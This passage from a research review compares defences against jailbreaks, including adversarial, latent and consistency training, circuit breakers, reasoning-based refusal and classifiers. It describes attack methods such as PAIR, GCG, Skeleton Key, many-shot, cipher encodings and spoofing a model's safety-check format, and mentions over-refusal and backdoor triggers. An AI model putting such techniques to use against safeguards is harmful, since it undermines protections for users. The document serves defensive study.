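Attacks that adapt over a conversation are a harder test. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker in which one language model plans a conversation, another conducts it, and a third scores each reply. When the score drops, another component rewrites the message. They applied this attack to 10,000 plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, replaced the harmful replies with refusals, and trained two small models on some of the resulting conversations.

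For Qwen 2.5 7B, the training lowered X-Teaming's success rate from 79.2% to 40.9%. The success rate of ActorAttack, an older conversational attack not used in the training, fell from 21.4% to 18.2%, a transfer ratio of about 0.31. For Llama 3.1 8B, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 80.5% to 22.6%, according to the paper's text, and ActorAttack's fell from 44.0% to 18.9%, a ratio of about 0.79. With a larger budget of plans and turns, X-Teaming still succeeded against the trained Llama model on 52.2% of requests. Transfer from the same examples differed greatly between the two models, as the results of Chang and colleagues would suggest.

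In October 2026, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues reported better results in *ReSI* from a method that keeps generating new attacks. It takes requests from WildJailbreak's training data, uses three automated methods to attack the current model with them, and trains the model on the attacks that succeed. It repeats this with the updated model for as long as safety improves without much loss of helpfulness. X-Teaming was not one of the three methods, so it serves as a held-out attack.

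| Model | WildJailbreak test, before and after | X-Teaming, before and after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05%, 0.45% | 80.50%, 16.98% | 0.82 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.15%, 2.60% | 100%, 27.67% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.15%, 0.70% | 98.74%, 37.74% | 0.63 |
| Safin-1 | 2.10%, 0.35% | 64.78%, 43.40% | 0.40 |

Most of these ratios are high, and X-Teaming succeeded less often against all four trained models than against leading models such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5, where its success rates ranged from 56.69% to 84.85%. But it still succeeded on 17% to 43% of requests to the trained models, which is a serious problem. The static test results were a poor predictor of this, since Safin-1 had the lowest attack success rate of the four on WildJailbreak and the highest under X-Teaming.

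The training method made a large difference. A3, a rival method that pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones, lowered Ministral's rate on the WildJailbreak test from 85.15% to 20.35% but left its rate on X-Teaming at 95.60%, a ratio of about 0.06. Renewing the attacks may explain the advantage of Zheng and colleagues' method, as it did for image classifiers. But their method also searched over training techniques and data mixtures, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The X-Teaming test used older open models to plan and write its attacks, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

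## Training a model's internal activations

WildJailbreak and its successors need attack prompts to train on, and nobody can write every possible prompt. Another family of defences trains on the model's internal states, because attacks with very different wording may have similar effects there. If so, a model that learns to refuse based on those states could resist attacks nobody has written yet.

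A language model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B), and each layer adjusts it using information from earlier tokens. The layers' outputs are the model's activations, which, unlike its parameters, differ with every prompt. Researchers treat each list as a vector, so they can measure how far a jailbreak moves it and in which direction. They can also add another vector partway through the calculation and see how the answer changes.

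### Do different jailbreaks look alike inside the model?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested the idea behind these defences. They gave models the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt to get one vector. They then compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the average similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66.

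The researchers then subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak from the activations while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. This stopped many of them from working, while subtracting a random vector of the same length did much less. Even the vector for GCG, whose suffixes look like gibberish, worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary English. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks seemed to make the model represent the request as less harmful. That can't fully explain the similarity between the vectors, because they remained nearly as similar after the researchers removed the harmfulness direction from them.

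These results suggest that attacks can share elements that their wording doesn't show. Researchers could measure these elements before testing a defence, which would make Thorndike and Woodworth's theory easier to refute. But Ball and colleagues built their vectors only from jailbreaks that worked, and left out encodings such as Base64. An attack that succeeds because safety training never covered its format might produce quite different activations.

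### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training takes the min-max method used for image classifiers and applies it to a model's internal activations. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) compares this to designing a building for five times its maximum load. Attackers cannot directly alter a deployed model's activations, but a model that withstands such tampering should also withstand the weaker changes a prompt can cause.

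Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into its earlier layers $f$ and its later layers $g$. They added the change $\delta_i$ to the activations between the two parts instead of to the input $x_i$, so with correct output $y_i$ the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

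As with images, training involves finding the most damaging change to the activations and teaching the model to give the correct output anyway. Some of these changes produce activations that no attacker could cause with a real input.

Casper and colleagues tested the method on 18 kinds of attack left out of training. At the same accuracy on ordinary images, an image classifier trained this way resisted those attacks better than one trained on altered pixels. Training on altered pixels made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to them than before, which is another case of negative transfer.

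The advantage nearly disappeared on text. The researchers trained a classifier on the violent stories from Redwood Research and tested it on a fixed set of attacks that people had written for that project. Altering the third layer's activations scored only about 1% better than altering the embeddings, on a combined measure of robustness and ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, on Llama 2 7B Chat with planted triggers, latent training removed the triggers better than embedding training on one dataset but worse on another. In some settings, both methods strengthened the response to the trigger, as Hubinger and colleagues had found with red-team prompts.

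None of these experiments involved jailbreaks. Later in 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues adapted the method to them by giving the search a specific harmful answer to aim for. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets out the objective for a prompt $x$ with a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|<6}\;\Bigl[L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),y\bigr)-L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

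The search now targets a change that makes the harmful answer likely and the safe one unlikely, and training then reverses the effect. That paper's search takes 16 steps and alters the embeddings and three later layers. Casper reported that targeted latent training outperformed R2D2, the model trained against GCG, with 35 to 750 times less computation. However, Li and colleagues' human red teamers succeeded on about three quarters of requests against a model with latent adversarial training.

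### Continuous attacks on embeddings

R2D2's training was slow because its attacks consisted of real tokens. Tokens can't be changed gradually, so GCG has to try many replacements. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead changed the embeddings, which can vary smoothly. By their count, each attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

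Their first method, CAT, looks for a change $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $\hat y$ as likely as possible, moving each token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. It then minimises

$$-\log\pi(y\mid x+\delta)+\log\pi(\hat y\mid x+\delta)+\mathcal L_{\text{chat}},$$

where $y$ is a fixed refusal and the last term is the usual loss on ordinary conversations. Limits on the first two terms stop training from pushing either too far.

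A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model $\pi$ with the original model $\pi_0$ through

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and minimises $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. The refusal should then be about seven times as likely, relative to the harmful answer, as it was in the original model without an attack. Training has no reason to push beyond that point, which should limit over-refusal.

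Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests with attacks made of real text. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks by repeated selection, and PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request based on the target's answers. The table shows the share of the 40 requests on which each attack succeeded and the share of harmless requests each model refused.

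| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None added | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 35% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | None added | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 0% |
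| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | None added | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 1% |

Protection carried over well to GCG but unevenly to PAIR. On Mistral, CAT cut GCG's success rate by 80% and PAIR's by only 14%, possibly because small embedding changes and GCG's suffixes both leave most of the request intact, whereas PAIR can put it in an entirely new setting. However, Zephyr resisted PAIR well after the same kind of training. The results don't give a transfer ratio because the researchers measured the attack used in training by its loss instead of its success rate.

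The altered embeddings seem to cause the gains. When the researchers repeated CAPO's fine-tuning without them, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case.

These tests were adaptive in a limited sense, since the attacks searched for prompts that worked on the trained models themselves, but nobody designed an attack around CAT or CAPO. Another attack, which combines a jailbreak template with a search for a suffix, succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none after either kind of training. With only 40 requests, however, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. Phi-3-Mini with CAPO, which resisted all three attacks in the table, gave harmful answers to 17.5% of requests when the prompt began with 64 examples of compliance.

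The study also helps explain R2D2's weaknesses. R2D2 refused 57.5% of the harmless requests, which were mostly commands with the same grammar as its harmful training examples. It would refuse a command to tell a story but agree when asked politely, and it sometimes agreed to harmful requests too when they were phrased politely instead of as commands. The grammar of a command had become one of the identical elements that triggered a refusal.

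### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, introduced representation rerouting, one of the defences in Li and colleagues' study. The method trains a model to disrupt its own harmful output whatever prompt led to it, so it doesn't require a search for attacks.

The method keeps an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison. Let $h_0$ be the copy's activations and $h_\theta$ those of the model in training. For harmful text $x$ and ordinary text $x'$, training minimises

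$$c_s\max\bigl(0,\cos(h_\theta(x),h_0(x))\bigr)+c_r\,\|h_\theta(x')-h_0(x')\|.$$

The first term rotates the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The weight $c_s$ starts high and falls during training, while $c_r$ rises. A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer and then produce nonsense, without giving a proper refusal.

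In the first tests, rerouting cut the average attack success rate from about 38% to 4% on Llama 3 8B and from about 77% to 10% on Mistral 7B. The attacks included prompts optimised against the defended models and direct tampering with embeddings and activations, but none were designed to get round rerouting. Researchers later developed such attacks and defeated it. Li and colleagues' human red teamers had already succeeded on about half of their requests. Casper noted that red teamers also found simple ways to get bomb-making instructions from CYGNET, the related commercial model, within about a day of its release.

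### Simulating jailbreaks without examples

Targeted latent training pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, so it may cover only one kind of failure. Two papers from 2026 instead look for many kinds of jailbroken activation without using jailbreak prompts or harmful answers as targets.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes a model's activations on harmful requests it refuses and extrapolates from them in various directions to simulate jailbroken states. It then trains a separate steering mechanism to push such states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. On three models and six well-known families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. These main results don't include attacks adapted to the steering.

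Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, published in October, explain how to make the simulated states diverse. They add one of 64 vectors to a model's activations at layer 10 and measure the resulting shift at layer 20, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. If $c_k$ is the average shift caused by vector $k$, they choose the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it satisfies

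$$\|C\|_*\le\sum_k\|c_k\|,$$

with equality only when the shifts are all at right angles to one another. Two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones have a norm of 2. Maximising it therefore favours large shifts in different directions. The researchers then train the model to refuse harmful requests under every vector while answering harmless ones much as before.

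They used seven kinds of attack to compare the result with targeted latent training. The scores in the table are a judge's ratings of how harmful the answers are, not attack success rates, and lower is better. The attack shown in its own column disguises requests as coding tasks. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the models refused.

| Model | Training | Six other attacks, average | Coding disguise | Harmless requests refused |
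|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 30.5 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Targeted | 8.6 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Target-free | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 14.6 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Targeted | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Target-free | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 55.0 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Targeted | 11.1 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
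| Mistral 7B | Target-free | 4.7 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted training worked well on the other attacks but barely reduced the harm from requests disguised as coding tasks. Target-free training reduced that harm by 63% to 73%, perhaps because some of its vectors made the model answer ordinary harmful requests with code.

The pattern fits the theory of varied practice. In a further experiment, fine-tuning on refusals without disturbing the activations made the fastest progress in training but gave much worse protection. Training with the 64 most dissimilar vectors out of 512 worked as well as training with all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity matters and the number of vectors doesn't. The result shows that 512 vectors were unnecessary, but testing whether diversity matters would require comparing the 64 dissimilar vectors with 64 similar ones.

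Several of the seven attacks normally search for prompts that work on the target model. The paper describes running attack prompts through each model but doesn't indicate that the searches were repeated for each defence, so its scores are best read as results on a fixed set of attacks. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that adding vectors explores only part of the activation space, and that real jailbreaks may change a model's activations in more complicated ways.

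### Rescaling attention heads

In November 2026, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, reported unusually strong transfer from very little training. Their method acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, selects 20% of the heads, and learns to turn their output up or down. For a head with output $o$ and query vector $q$ (which determines what information the head looks for), the new output is $\alpha o$, where

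$$\alpha=\exp\left[\log 5\cdot\tanh\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top}w}{\sqrt d}+b\right)\right].$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the query vector rescaled to a standard size, $d$ is the number of entries in it, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The factor $\alpha$ depends on the prompt and can range from one fifth to five. Training selects the heads and learns their scaling together, using harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with the original model's answers.

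The researchers built the defence using only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. When the harmful examples came from three families (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG), five models rejected an average of 96.6% of prompts from nine kinds of attack. When all 15 were plain harmful requests, the models rejected 96.4%. In both cases, they refused about 10% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 8.6% without the defence.

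The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the attacks, so training accounts for only part of the 96.4% rejection rate. Training on plain requests lowered the average attack success rate from 9.6% to 0.7% on new plain requests and from 31.2% to 3.9% on the other eight kinds of attack, a transfer ratio of about 0.94. In the WildJailbreak experiments, the ratio from plain requests to disguised ones was only 0.20. Those experiments started from a model with no safety training, whereas Obidov and colleagues may have needed only to strengthen refusals that their models had already learned.

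Six of the nine kinds of attack use gradients to search for strings of tokens, so the average gives a lot of weight to similar attacks. But transfer to the others was nearly as good. The success rate fell from 42.8% to 5.6% for human-written jailbreaks and from 51.1% to 6.2% for PAIR. With AttentionSwitch, the model also gave helpful answers to 97.7% of ordinary harmless requests. Standard fine-tuning on 30 examples from the three families rejected 96.1% of attacks, but the model then gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of those requests.

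The GCG and PAIR prompts in this main test appear to have come from searches against the undefended models. The researchers also reran both attacks directly against models defended by training on plain requests. Averaged over the two attacks and five models, the rerun attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the fixed prompts and 40.8% without the defence. The difference was especially large for PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B, where AttentionSwitch reduced the success rate from 28.5% to 1.7% on fixed prompts, but only to 21.7% when PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model.

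## Training a model to reason about a request or to answer it consistently

The defences described so far teach a model to refuse without teaching it why. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the company's written safety rules and trains it to apply them before it answers. If Judd's theory of general principles holds for language models, this method should help most against attacks that look different from the training examples.

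### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI gives two reasons why ordinary safety training fails. The model has to answer without time to work through difficult cases, and it has to infer the rules from many labelled examples. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* supports the second point. It found that plain refusal training made models rely on superficial shortcuts, while training them to reason from safety guidelines improved their resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

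OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It adds the relevant safety rules to each training prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought (reasoning that comes before the answer) that refers to them, so people don't have to write the reasoning or the answers. A second model, which has access to the rules, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the first model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the filtering model to score its answers.

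OpenAI's main example is a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, with an instruction not to reveal the decoded text. The o1 model decoded the request in its chain of thought, recognised the trick, found the rule that applied and refused. Reasoning could help against any encoding the model can read, because the rules apply to the decoded text. But this single example doesn't show whether the safety training included ciphers. OpenAI reports strong generalisation to situations outside the training, but its announcement gives no success rates for encodings or languages.

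Two small studies suggest that transfer between languages depends on how the reasoning is taught. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. All three then became more vulnerable to jailbreaks in a multilingual test, with success rates rising by up to 16.6 percentage points. The models were trained on o1-mini's answers without its reasoning, but no comparison group received both, so the missing reasoning may not be the cause. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a BlueDot student project, found that safety carried over to other languages better when the reasoning in the training data was translated along with the prompts. This suggests the model had not learned a fully general principle, which shouldn't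 need translating, but the project tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that don't reason about safety rules, and he expects attackers to develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought. Attacks that weren't designed for reasoning models could also work. For example, rewording requests in the past tense worked against o1-preview, an earlier model in the same series.

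### Answer-Then-Check

An attacker can disguise the purpose of a request, but a useful answer will often reveal it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in Answer-Then-Check, a defence built at ByteDance. The model first writes a summary, one to five sentences long, of the answer it would give. It then checks the summary against a safety policy and either answers or refuses. The user sees only the final reply.

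The training set, ReSA, contains 80,426 examples, 56% of them harmless requests. About four fifths of the prompts come directly from WildJailbreak. The researchers made the rest by applying three automated attacks to plain WildJailbreak requests: PAIR, PAP (which rewrites a request using a persuasion technique) and GPTFuzzer (which varies jailbreak templates written by people). A model without safety training drafted the harmful answers, and other models wrote the summaries and safety checks.

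Cao and colleagues compared training on all four sources with training on the WildJailbreak prompts alone. They tested both versions on TAP, which explores a branching tree of prompts, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in another scenario. Neither attack was in the training data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 313 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, as scored by the HarmBench classifier. All three attacks adjust their prompts based on the target's answers.

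| Added training | TAP | ReNeLLM | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 73.8% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary WildJailbreak answers, 262,000 examples | 52.1% | 24.3% | 0.6% |
| Answer-Then-Check, WildJailbreak only, 63,000 examples | 21.1% | 7.3% | 24.9% |
| Answer-Then-Check, four sources, 80,000 examples | 9.9% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

The second and third rows come close to a fair test of whether reasoning helps, because both kinds of training used prompts from WildJailbreak. Both models resisted plain harmful requests about equally well, with failure rates of 1% or less, but the one trained to reason did much better against TAP and ReNeLLM. Judd's theory predicts this pattern. But GPTFuzzer succeeded about forty times as often against the model trained to reason. Its templates may have features that ordinary refusal training had already taught the other model to reject.

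Adding the other three sources roughly halved the success rates of TAP and ReNeLLM. The drop was similar with Llama Guard as the judge, from 25.6% to 14.4% for TAP and from 26.2% to 15.3% for ReNeLLM. Cao and colleagues credit the greater variety of attacks, which fits the theory of varied practice. But the larger dataset also had 17,000 more examples, and one of the added attacks, PAIR, resembles TAP in using a language model to revise the prompt after each answer. With PAIR as the trained attack and TAP as the new one, the transfer ratio for the full dataset is about 0.98 by the HarmBench classifier and 1.2 by Llama Guard. These ratios are high, but they measure fairly near transfer because the two attacks are similar.

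Cao and colleagues also found that 500 examples protected the model about as well as the full dataset. This result is weaker than it sounds because they tested the smaller sets only on plain requests and fixed prompts from PAIR, PAP and DeepInception, which hides requests inside nested fictional scenes. The full dataset includes PAIR and PAP, and ordinary WildJailbreak training already stopped most DeepInception attacks. They didn't test the model trained on 500 examples against TAP or ReNeLLM, and they trained it for 15 passes through the data instead of two.

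Unusually, the training improved safety without increasing over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen refused 5.6% before the training and 3.6% after it. A version trained with reinforcement learning refused 0.4%, and TAP succeeded against it on none of the 313 requests, as scored by the HarmBench classifier. The checks increased the time needed to answer a set of mathematics problems from 58 seconds to 77, though another version, trained to skip the check on ordinary questions, took 62.

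The check can also fail. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with fixed PAIR prompts, the model wrote a harmful summary and then labeled it safe 8.0% of the time. An attacker who knows its format can exploit the check. Adding an imitation of it with a blank summary raised those prompts' success rate from 10.2% to 21.7%. Cao and colleagues propose blocking user messages that contain the special markers, which would stop this version of the attack but not others aimed at the reasoning.

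### Consistency training

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model to treat a disguised request as it already treats the plain one. They sample an answer $y$ to the plain request $x$ from the original model $\pi_0$, then use standard fine-tuning to train the model to give $y$ in response to the disguised version $\tilde x$.

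A second method makes the model's activations match instead of its answers. If $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, it minimises the average of

$$\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{0,t,l}(x)\|^2$$

over all layers and over the closing tokens that the two prompts share.

The researchers disguised requests from HarmBench with role play, added text, and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only pairs where the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs depending on the model. They tested attacks on 1,068 prompts from ClearHarm and 2,040 from WildGuardTest. They measured over-refusal on 86 requests from XSTest and 105 harmless disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

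| Added training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Refused, XSTest | Refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Consistent answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Answers from an older Gemini | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

Training the model to answer consistently gave strong protection but made it refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the original model had refused, so they in effect trained the model to refuse disguised harmful prompts, with no harmless prompts in the same style. Training data of this kind also caused severe over-refusal in the WildJailbreak experiments. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless examples would fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

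Training on refusals written by an older model also worked fairly well. On Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, it worked much better than training on Gemma's own refusals, with an attack success rate on ClearHarm of 3.9% against 33.7%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from pairing disguised prompts with refusals, whichever model wrote them. The test prompts included both disguises used in training and new ones, and the researchers did not report results for the two groups separately, so the transfer ratio is unknown.

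### Learning from the model's own attempts

A fixed set of answers never shows the model how to correct its own mistakes. In May 2026, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write its own answer to the disguised request at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model then assessed that answer as if it were a reply to the plain request. Training reduces the expected value of

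$$\sum_t\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $y$ is now its own answer to $\tilde x$. If the model begins to comply, the sum is large, because the frozen copy would probably have refused the plain request.

The researchers used a static set of 200 harmful requests disguised with PAIR-style role play, 100 for training and 100 for testing. They also built an adaptive attacker by training another language model separately against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests. The attacker then tried 83 others, with eight sessions of up to five attempts at each request. The table shows the share of requests on which the attacks succeeded and the models' scores on difficult science questions.

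| Model | Added training | Static attacks | Adaptive attacker | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed answers | 0% | 16.9% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Own attempts | 0% | 0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed answers | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Own attempts | 0% | 1.2% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% |
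| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed answers | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Own attempts | 1.1% | 0% | 57.6% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the static attacks and differed clearly only against the adaptive attacker. Elsewhere in the paper, Han and colleagues give lower success rates for this attacker against fixed-answer training, about 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models, so the size of that difference is uncertain. The requests were new, but the attacker learned from PAIR examples, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to other styles of attack, such as encodings or suffixes.

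The models lost more of their abilities than the title suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 percentage points on the science questions even with the better method. Fixed-answer training severely damaged gpt-oss-20b's abilities, which makes its perfect record against the adaptive attacker much less impressive. Han and colleagues say that this model also over-refused, but give no over-refusal rates for the jailbreak experiments.

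### A principle or extra computation?

A model that reasons about safety does more computation before it answers, which might explain its greater resistance even if it hasn't learned a general principle. Mowshowitz notes that o1's safety results improved somewhat as it spent more computation on each answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains (2026)* improves the safety of reasoning models at answer time by tracing unsafe behaviour to the base model.

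Cao and colleagues argue that answer-time methods aren't enough without safety training. They compared their defence, Answer-Then-Check, with prompts that told existing models to think about safety first, and with their own small version of deliberative alignment, trained on the same requests. The table shows how often fixed PAIR and PAP prompts succeeded, as scored by Llama Guard, and how many harmless XSTest requests each model refused.

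| Defence | PAIR prompts | PAP prompts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no added instructions | 68.7% | 45.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, told to put safety first | 27.8% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, no added instructions | 82.4% | 47.0% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, told to put safety first | 15.7% | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| Deliberative alignment, small version | 15.3% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check | 10.2% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

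The trained defences did best on both safety and over-refusal, but their training had included PAIR and PAP. The instructions achieved much of the gain without training. They also included a rule and worked examples, so we can't attribute their effect to computation alone. The two trained defences performed similarly, which suggests that drafting an answer first adds only a little to reasoning about the request.

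Other results suggest that computation isn't the whole explanation. Irpan and colleagues turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode, and training it to answer consistently still stopped most of the attacks. After reinforcement learning, the summaries in Answer-Then-Check were almost entirely safe, with an average score of 0.995, up from 0.792, so the later check had little left to catch. More reasoning can even make a model less safe. Some reasoning models assume an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned, such as a security test, and then comply with a harmful request.

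Training therefore seems to add something that extra computation doesn't, but the model may have learned a habit of refusing rather than a principle. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two models on the same prompts and refusals, give only one of them the reasons for refusing, and test both on new styles of attack with written reasoning switched off. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues study the related problem of how to keep the benefits of safety reasoning without having the model write it out. They want to avoid visible reasoning because it can leak harmful information and show attackers how the model decides what to refuse.

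## Separate classifiers trained on generated attacks

The defences covered so far mostly change how the main model, the one that answers the user, responds to an attack. A developer can also leave that model unchanged and add a classifier, a second model used to block unsafe exchanges. An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the main model is generating it, and can stop it partway.

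A classifier is quicker to retrain than the main model. Retraining the main model to stop an attack can damage its other abilities, as fixed-answer training did to gpt-oss-20b, so the developer has to test everything again. A classifier only sorts text into two kinds and can be much smaller than the model it guards. The developer can also make it more or less cautious by changing the score at which it blocks text.

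*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer classifiers. The Anthropic researchers first tried fine-tuning against red-team attacks that had succeeded, but the protection didn't generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers will fail to foresee some jailbreaks but may see one soon after somebody starts using it. A language model then turns a single observed attack into many variants, which apply the same strategy to other harmful requests, and the developer trains a defence on them.

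The experiment covered six strategies. For each one, the defence received one successful example, and Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts to write variants of it. The test attacks used different harmful requests and came in two sets, one using the observed version of each strategy and the other an altered version.

| Strategy | Observed version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another model revises the request until it works | Adds translated words, stray characters and misspellings |
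| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually towards the harmful request | Also encodes the user's messages |
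| Cipher | Writes the request in a simple cipher or as character codes | Writes it in Morse code |

Peng and colleagues compared five defences:

- Fine-tuning an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Showing Llama Guard 2 the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt.
- Filtering prompts with regular expressions (search patterns for text) written by another language model.
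- Training a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts.
- Adding a reminder to the user's prompt, worded to neutralise the most similar known attack.

Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. On average across three chat models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the observed strategies and by 93.6% for the altered versions, a transfer ratio of 0.936/0.996, or about 0.94. Regular expressions also did well on the observed strategies, but lost much more of their effectiveness on the altered ones. The theory of identical elements would predict this, because regular expressions match only the surface of a text.

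Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the observed examples, about 12% of attacks in the two test sets combined still succeeded. With variants from 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% did. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less, although some of its output was useless because it kept the attack's disguise but left out the harmful request.

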